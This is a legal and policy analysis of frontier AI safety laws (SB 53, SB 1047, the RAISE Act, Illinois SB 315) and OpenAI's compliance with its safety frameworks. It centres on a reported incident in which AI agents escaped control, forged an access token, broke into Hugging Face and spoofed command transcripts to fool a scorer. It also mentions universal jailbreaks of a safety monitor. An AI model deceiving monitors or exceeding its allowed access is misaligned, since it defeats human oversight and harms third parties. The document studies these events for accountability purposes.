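SB 53's clause on model weights covers unauthorized access, theft or alteration only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The attack injured nobody, so the clause did not apply, regardless of what the agents accessed.

Another clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack fits two of the ways the law says a catastrophe could happen, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, but it was far too small. The stolen code probably counts as property, since the Legislature defined property to include intangible property, but the published accounts don't put the damage anywhere near the law's $1 billion threshold.

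The clause that comes closest to describing the hack covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for days, and it would have had to report this if the clause did not require death or bodily injury.

The deception clause applies, even without an injury, when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that company's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

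The agents used deceptive techniques. They learned to show one command in a transcript while running another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST" instead. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. They found only small trials, but couldn't rule out subtler cases.

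It is less clear that the agents used these techniques *against the developer*. Wherever the investigators found agents reasoning about altering transcripts, the agents aimed to trick the automated scorer, not a human. OpenAI could use this as a defence, but it isn't a very strong one. The agents believed that the scorer was part of OpenAI's test, and OpenAI's staff would use the same transcripts to check what an agent had done. The clause also doesn't require that a person be fooled. The forged access token of 26 June may be an even better example of techniques used against the developer, since agents used a fake credential to defeat OpenAI's own access controls.

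The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer, such as a test of whether a model would secretly falsify its logs. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, was meant to elicit the hacking of a particular program through a particular flaw. Its instructions stated that agents would fail if they used any other method. The misuse of Artifactory in May happened during training, so the exclusion is even less relevant there.

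The hardest condition to meet is that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. The spoofing was small in scale, and the transcripts still showed the steps needed to set it up. But the agents that were learning to hide their commands belonged to a group of hundreds that was attacking another company without human direction. Hidden commands would make a larger attack of that kind harder to notice and stop. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", and no court appears to have interpreted it. The clause may well not have applied, but a cautious company would have had good reason to report the incident anyway.

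### What the state concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but hundreds of AI agents breaking into a company on their own initiative is not a routine cybersecurity incident. The statement also doesn't address deception.

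Snow also spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified transcripts. Cal OES doesn't appear to have said whether that evidence changed its view.

At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't settle this because incident reports are confidential, and a company that decides an event falls below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision.

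### How the definition became so narrow

Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident shortly before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The analysis doesn't name the categories, but they are most likely unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control, since both clauses require death or bodily injury. The changes were published only the week before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

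According to the list, the bill's supporters also accepted a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and gave up the requirement that companies publish their risk assessments for models they use internally.

The narrowing is hard to reconcile with the committee's own stated purpose for incident reporting, which was for potential harms to be "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". Officials can't do that if most reports reach them only after a death or an injury. The underlying problem was already known. The same analysis described an AI program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race.

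### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Its text largely supports him. Developers would have had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model autonomously doing things that no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. In either case, the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, but the harm itself didn't have to occur. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack didn't increase the risk, but it would have had a much weaker case than it has under SB 53.

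SB 1047 could also have led to larger penalties. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a developer whose model caused theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could face a first-offence penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold, that would be $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

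It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take extra measures against loss of control.

The reporting deadline might have mattered too. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. Under a 72-hour rule that covered such an event, it would have had to tell the state by 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An early report would have helped only if someone in the state government had understood what the takeover meant, which OpenAI's own incident leaders had not.

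### The same facts in New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force in July 2026, and they probably wouldn't have required a report if they had been. Both define critical safety incidents much as California's law does, so OpenAI's duty to report would again have depended on the falsified transcripts and the forged token.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it instead of 15 days, and couldn't have waited until it was sure.

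New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025, in a version of the RAISE Act that used much of SB 1047's language, including autonomous behaviour and failed controls. The amendment that replaced this version dropped the broader definition and became law less than four months before the attack.

### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). It was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could get past another organization's security controls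 and expose its confidential information.

The new definition would do more good than the extension to training and evaluation. SB 53 already covers developers that are still training a frontier model and incidents from internal use. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting requirement because it injured nobody, not because OpenAI was still testing the models. The extension would close a smaller gap, since a model partway through training may not yet have passed the 10^26 threshold.

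OpenAI's wording also has a gap, because it protects only third parties. A simpler fix would be to remove the injury condition from the clause on loss of control. The table compares how the two changes would probably have applied to the events of 2026.

| Event | SB 53 now | SB 53 with no injury condition for loss of control | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get online without permission, May | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Unclear |
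| Agents take over Artifactory, 26 June to 5 July | Arguable, because of the forged token | Reportable | Probably not, because OpenAI ran the service itself |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Arguable, because of the falsified transcripts | Reportable | Reportable |

Only the change to the loss-of-control clause would clearly have covered the takeover of Artifactory, the last event that could have given the state a useful warning. That change would also produce many more reports. OpenAI alone has told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control. If five companies each had 80 in a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, and many would probably concern agents that did no damage outside the company. Officials could overlook the important one, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they saw the 27 June alert and let the test continue.

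A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and a company that monitors its agents less will discover fewer. Wijk and colleagues had a related worry that their own work might make AI developers less willing to bring in outside researchers after serious incidents.

These drawbacks look manageable. The law requires only a "short and plain statement" of each incident, and a few specialists could read eight a week. Under-reporting has drawbacks too. KQED pointed out in July that no one in Sacramento or Washington knew how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to disclose it.

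Triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, is important. SB 53 already includes a little triage, since Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Triage will matter more if Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are right that incidents in which models gain unauthorized access will become more frequent and more serious.

One workable arrangement would sort incidents by what the agents reached. Developers would have 72 hours to report a break-in at another organization or a takeover of their own security controls. They could use the summaries they already send Cal OES to list escapes they had contained. Each event would count as one incident regardless of how many agents were involved, so an attack by 700 agents would require one report.

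No amendment widening the definition of a critical safety incident appears to have passed by mid-November 2026. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that decide which models and companies fall under the law, so legislators will have to take up the definition of an incident on their own initiative.

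## How can anyone tell whether a company follows its own safety framework?

Without an auditor, outsiders can check only a small part of a framework. They can see whether a company published what it promised to, and sometimes they can catch it contradicting itself, but the rest of the framework covers tests, meetings and internal controls that they can't see. Some promises are also so vague that even someone with full access couldn't tell whether the company had kept them.

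### Which promises can outsiders check?

OpenAI, for example, has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older than SB 53. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and lists the safeguards that each level requires. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its safety framework under SB 53. This second document also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's safety rules for the European Union.

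Promises to publish information are the easiest to check. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that its disclosures about major deployments "will include the scope of testing performed", the tests in each of three risk categories, and the reasons for the decision to deploy. Anyone can compare these promises with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a programming model released that February and includes test results in all three categories. If OpenAI had left out cybersecurity, readers could have noticed on the day of release.

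Other promises are just as precise, but only insiders can check them. Before each deployment, OpenAI's test results must be "compiled into a Capabilities Report that is submitted to the SAG", the Safety Advisory Group of company leaders that recommends safeguards. Outsiders cannot find out whether the group received the report in time. Nor can they check the promise in the Frontier Governance Framework to encrypt the weights of unreleased models. The attorney general could demand the relevant records in an investigation, and an Illinois auditor will be able to ask for them from 2028.

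Companies also make promises that they could hardly break. The Preparedness Framework requires models at the High level to have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one of these safeguards was a monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a safeguard on a whole range of forbidden requests. Of their 21 submissions, six were complete universal jailbreaks and 14 were partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

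OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, and that it could detect users who succeeded and fix jailbreaks once they became public. The monitor is only one of several safeguards, so OpenAI may be right. But because the framework never states how much risk is too much, no test result could show that the company had broken its promise. The Frontier Governance Framework is even looser, committing OpenAI to adjusting its safeguards "as appropriate, to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels".

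### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

OpenAI's loose wording is typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

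Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot just by copying each other.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
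| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written rather than what they did, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. The researchers also acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The comparison with nuclear and aviation companies is harsh, since those companies have had decades to develop their practices.

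The study's findings about wording are more useful for judging compliance. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a limited version of this, which allows the company to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but requires it to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

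Stelling and colleagues also point out that what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". A court would have to decide what, if anything, a phrase like "acceptable levels" requires. Until one does, the threat of penalties gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

OpenAI's two documents are consistent with this incentive. The highest cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework's sections on risk tiers and mitigations do not require this halt. They bar deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable and allow development to continue when it is acceptable.

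The more demanding promise is therefore in the document that OpenAI doesn't designate as its framework under California law. This may be innocent, since OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet the baseline requirements of several laws at once, but a lawyer trying to limit the company's liability would have divided the promises in much the same way.

### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

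In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company wasn't sure the model had reached that threshold, but couldn't rule it out. In OpenAI's tests, the model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks (12 of 15), compared with 53% for its predecessor.

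If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI came close to conceding this in the system card. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this couldn't prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of how its protections work and how much risk remains.

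OpenAI responded that the framework didn't require the safeguards for this model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

The framework's text supports the Midas Project more than OpenAI. Its list of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI can point to the description of the risk beside that list, where the phrase "in conjunction with" appears. The framework also accepts a model's lack of autonomy as a possible argument that the model is safe from misalignment. But OpenAI would normally make that argument in a Safeguards Report, so the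 argument looks more like a way to meet the safeguards requirement than a reason to skip it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, also says the cybersecurity rule "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, but a court might not adopt it.

Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had complied, because nobody had a good test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it lacked robust evaluations and relied on substitutes, together with the judgment of its own experts. The published evidence pointed both ways:

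- The security firm Irregular gave the model a set of challenges that involved planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and it solved none of them.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
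- The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and autonomy inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it didn't apply the safeguards because the model's autonomy hadn't been clearly demonstrated. The cautious approach it took to cybersecurity would have required those safeguards.

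It also isn't settled whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. Nolan's February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, but in July Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, called the same framework a voluntary commitment. If the Frontier Governance Framework was already OpenAI's only legal framework in February, the state would have to find a breach of that framework's looser text. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, whatever OpenAI calls it.

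Good faith wouldn't excuse a company for breaching a binding commitment in its framework. California's law has a good-faith exception for false statements, but not for a company's failure to comply with its own framework. An honest mistake about the wording could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation appears to be public as of mid-November 2026.

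### When only the company knows that a rule applies

The attack on Hugging Face revived the dispute in July. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. His argument was stronger than in February because it accepted OpenAI's own reading of the framework. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the attack suggested that its models also had long-range autonomy. The attack didn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, or that OpenAI had no safeguards, since safeguards can exist and still fail.

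Johnston and Calvin also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. The agents had exploited previously unknown flaws, but the definition may require more serious ones, such as flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The other way to meet the definition depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether the attack was new enough, and reasonable experts could disagree about both. Nolan reported that OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about whether its models had met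 the Critical standard, and promised a technical report instead.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, so it told the public quickly. But the evidence came from internal tests, and nobody outside the company could have known about the problem if OpenAI had stayed silent. The instruction to "halt further development" is clear, but OpenAI decides when it applies and writes the standards that would let development continue.

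### Can a company change its framework just before a release?

Johnston called the alleged breach in February "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

SB 53 does very little to prevent a company from changing its safety framework just before a release. The company has 30 days to publish and justify the change, and it can release a model during that time. Suppose a company's framework requires two outside teams to test a model's safeguards, and only one team has finished. On 1 March the company reduces the requirement to one team, and on 2 March it releases the model. It has until 31 March to publish and explain the change, and by then millions of people may be using the model.

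The company would still have to publish a transparency report by 2 March, with a summary of the steps it took to follow its framework. For up to four weeks, the public would be comparing that report with an outdated framework. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the published one does, because otherwise a company could excuse a breach by pointing to an unpublished change. If the company told the public during those weeks that it was following its framework, without mentioning the change, that statement might also be misleading.

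Nobody has to approve the justification, and the law sets no standard for a good one. But the law does at least require a company to publish its reasons, which developers had not always done. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

A company can also avoid having to justify a change by calling it a clarification. OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the cybersecurity rule in a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published the same day as the card's test results. It said it would make the meaning more explicit in future versions. If the Preparedness Framework was binding and the note materially changed it, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a revised framework and a justification, but it had no such duty if the note only explained what the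 framework had always meant.

### What release reports and confidential summaries can show

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that release reports can provide useful evidence. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation partly because OpenAI had disclosed the High rating, described the limits of its monitoring and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. A less candid report would have given critics less evidence. The next company in this position may well write a shorter one for that reason, since SB 53 requires only summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

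Release reports also contain little about companies' internal use of their models, the subject of the Midas Project's complaint. That information belongs in the confidential summaries that large developers send to Cal OES. But SB 53 requires them to summarize only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that decides a safeguard doesn't apply may never carry out the assessment that would show whether that decision was right.

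Even a revealing summary might not reach the attorney general. The clause that lets Cal OES share incident reports with other state agencies doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The attorney general could try to obtain them in an investigation, but he would first need a reason to open one.

### The ban on false statements

Under SB 53, a company that skips a test its framework requires and then claims to have followed the framework could face two penalties, one for skipping the test and one for the false claim. The ban on false claims may also cover routine reassurances, such as OpenAI's statement in February that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, because complying with the law includes complying with the framework.

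Legislators added the good-faith exception late in the bill's passage, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The exception covers only statements that are reasonable as well as sincere, so an executive who repeats a claim nobody has checked may not be protected.

Vague wording helps a company here too. If a framework has two plausible readings, a company that chooses the more convenient one can usually argue that its statement was reasonable. The ban is much more useful against false factual claims, such as an announcement that outside experts tested a model when they didn't.

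In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one contributor objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, because SB 53 doesn't require either. The good-faith exception reduces the worry, and a company can't avoid the subject completely because it has to publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. The ban probably deprives the public of some frank speculation by executives, but it gives readers more reason to believe the formal documents.

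### Whistleblowers, and who the law leaves out

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about whether a company kept promises that only insiders can check. Someone on a safety team may know that a report never reached the Safety Advisory Group, or that managers released a model before a test was complete. Because breaking a framework violates SB 53, the law protects a covered employee who reports a breach to the attorney general, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. They don't have to show that anyone was in danger.

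SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include journalists or watchdog groups, so an employee who gave the Midas Project evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex could not have relied on this part of the law.

Earlier versions of the bill protected contractors, but the Assembly committee's list of late changes includes removing that protection. This is a serious gap because outsiders do much of the work that a framework depends on. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. Staff at such firms might see that a developer had misdescribed their results, but they aren't the developer's employees. A contractor who loses work after reporting a problem would have to look for protection in other laws or their contract.

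The law's defenders can partly answer Winshell's criticism that the protection is an illusion, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law for employees outside the covered group. The general law protects workers who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking the law. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to violate its own framework, an ordinary engineer who reports a violation to the attorney general should be protected too.

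This works only if the company has broken a promise or another rule. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team discovers that a model can evade the company's monitoring, and the framework is too vague to require a response. A member of the safety team could report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company had broken no law, but the engineer would have to identify a violation. A vague framework makes that harder, and also makes it harder for the state to hold the company to account.

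The act also protects covered employees who go to court over retaliation. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

In 2027, outsiders will get their first official figures on whether employees are using these protections. From 1 January that year, the attorney general must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, combined information about the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed.

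## What do civil-society groups do to pass, defend and police these laws?

A few nonprofits helped write the frontier laws, negotiated over what lawmakers cut from them, and now do much of the public checking on whether companies comply. They are far smaller than those companies. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, had three full-time employees when Newsom signed the bill, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that only the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California.

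### Writing and sponsoring bills

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill or takes it on as its own project. Sponsors usually help draft the text, recruit supporters, send witnesses to hearings and advise the author on which amendments to accept, but they have no vote. In Illinois and New York, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces the bill.

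In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill. SB 53 had three sponsors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. The Secure AI Project is a policy nonprofit whose staff include Thomas Woodside, a machine-learning specialist. Economic Security California Action works mostly on economic policy. It and Encode had also sponsored SB 1047.

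By September 2025 the committee's list of supporters had 56 entries, three of which appear to be Encode under different names. The list included AI safety researchers, unions, children's advocates and the University of California. Some of them had another reason to like the bill, because it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that the university would host if possible. Unions got three of the planning group's 14 seats, and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups got another three.

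Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape SB 315 in Illinois. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that he told a committee three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

Fathom, another nonprofit, promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a state recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. It sponsored California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Moses lists SB 813 among the state's current laws and gives 1 May 2027 as the deadline for the criteria that IVOs must meet. Developers don't have to use IVOs.

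### Defending state laws and watching companies

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was among the many groups that opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener presented his expanded SB 53 as building on that vote.

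The groups have had less success getting Congress to pass its own rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to Senate leaders that Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others also signed. The signers asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by mid-November.

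Other groups track what companies promise and do. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), the Midas Project, whose founder Tyler Johnston was its only employee in 2025, produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. In February 2026 the group made an allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI responded with a public explanation but isn't known to have been penalized. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity's survival, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The highest grade in July 2025 was Anthropic's C+.

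The institute's researchers also look for weaknesses in the laws. When Newsom signed SB 53, Alexandra Tsalidis criticised it for requiring developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft causes injury. She told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" and could signal a loss of control. New York's bill had no such condition until the March 2026 amendment added one.

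### One clause in four bills

The independent audit shows what the groups could win and what they had to give up.

| Bill | What the audit clause required | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | An outside auditor checks compliance with the act, using a state board's standards | Newsom vetoed the whole bill |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Independent audits from 2030 | Lawmakers deleted it shortly before the final vote |
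| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | An outside auditor checks compliance, with yearly reports to the attorney general | Lawmakers deleted it before passing the bill |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | An outside auditor checks each year whether a company follows its framework and the disclosure rules | Became law, with audits from 2028 |

The fight over SB 1047 was about much more than audits. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations registered against the bill, and in his veto message Newsom mainly objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people use them. The scholars he then appointed recommended independent assessment, so Wiener had good grounds for putting audits in SB 53.

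The committee's analysis lists the removal of the audit first among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Nobody in the Capitol has claimed responsibility for it. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted individual edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". His communications director said only that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener also talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

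After the cuts, the trade groups TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) acknowledged improvements but still opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. But the sponsors got a bill that Anthropic publicly supported and Newsom was willing to sign. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

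MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that concerns about the cost and effectiveness of the RAISE Act's audit clause led New York lawmakers to remove it, along with the whistleblower protections, before they passed the bill in June 2025. Alex Bores, the bill's author in the Assembly, said existing labour law covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports instead that New York passed the audit requirement and dropped it after months of negotiation. MultiState's account is more reliable because it dates from the week the bill passed and lists the audit as already removed.

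The later negotiations with Governor Hochul weakened the act in other ways. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* that AI companies asked for something closer to SB 53, and that the parts she removed included a requirement for detailed safety standards. New York still requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but a LessWrong post, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, points out that a company can meet this requirement equally well with rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants".

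Illinois lawmakers announced SB 315, which included an audit requirement, on 13 May 2026. Wisor argued for the requirement by saying that AI companies "grade their own homework", WIRED reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said nothing he saw in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

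Lawmakers amended the bill to address some of the critics' concerns. They set out who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also delayed the audit from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens couldn't sue under the act. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency had asked for changes, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

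It probably also helped that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and that the audit was fairly modest. An auditor under SB 1047 would have checked compliance with a law that banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company follows its own framework. Wisor said in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could pass such an audit and still release something risky.

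No state has passed a frontier AI law against the combined opposition of the leading developers. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York rewrote its law along lines the companies had asked for, and two of the biggest developers supported the Illinois measure. Civil-society groups can propose an idea to legislators, but so far they have needed at least one large company to accept it.

### The case against the laws

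In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected that the bill's revenue threshold would miss small developers of dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The scholars Newsom appointed had given the same warning. The trade groups also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential risk summaries from Cal OES. This fear is reasonable, although the state receives only summaries, which should be less useful to a thief than full test results.

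Their complaint about a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" is weaker, because that is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. That would do little harm when a form is late, but a company that had released a model without the tests it promised could leave it in public use for two months without being fined.

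Illinois's audit requirement applies only to firms with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called it an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. He argued that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that small firms adapting other companies' models could fall under the definition of a frontier developer. He may be right about growth, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor, and the law probably doesn't cover a small firm that only makes light changes to someone else's model.

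Kudon's argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about DeepSeek, because if a law covers small companies with powerful models, some small companies will have to pay for compliance.

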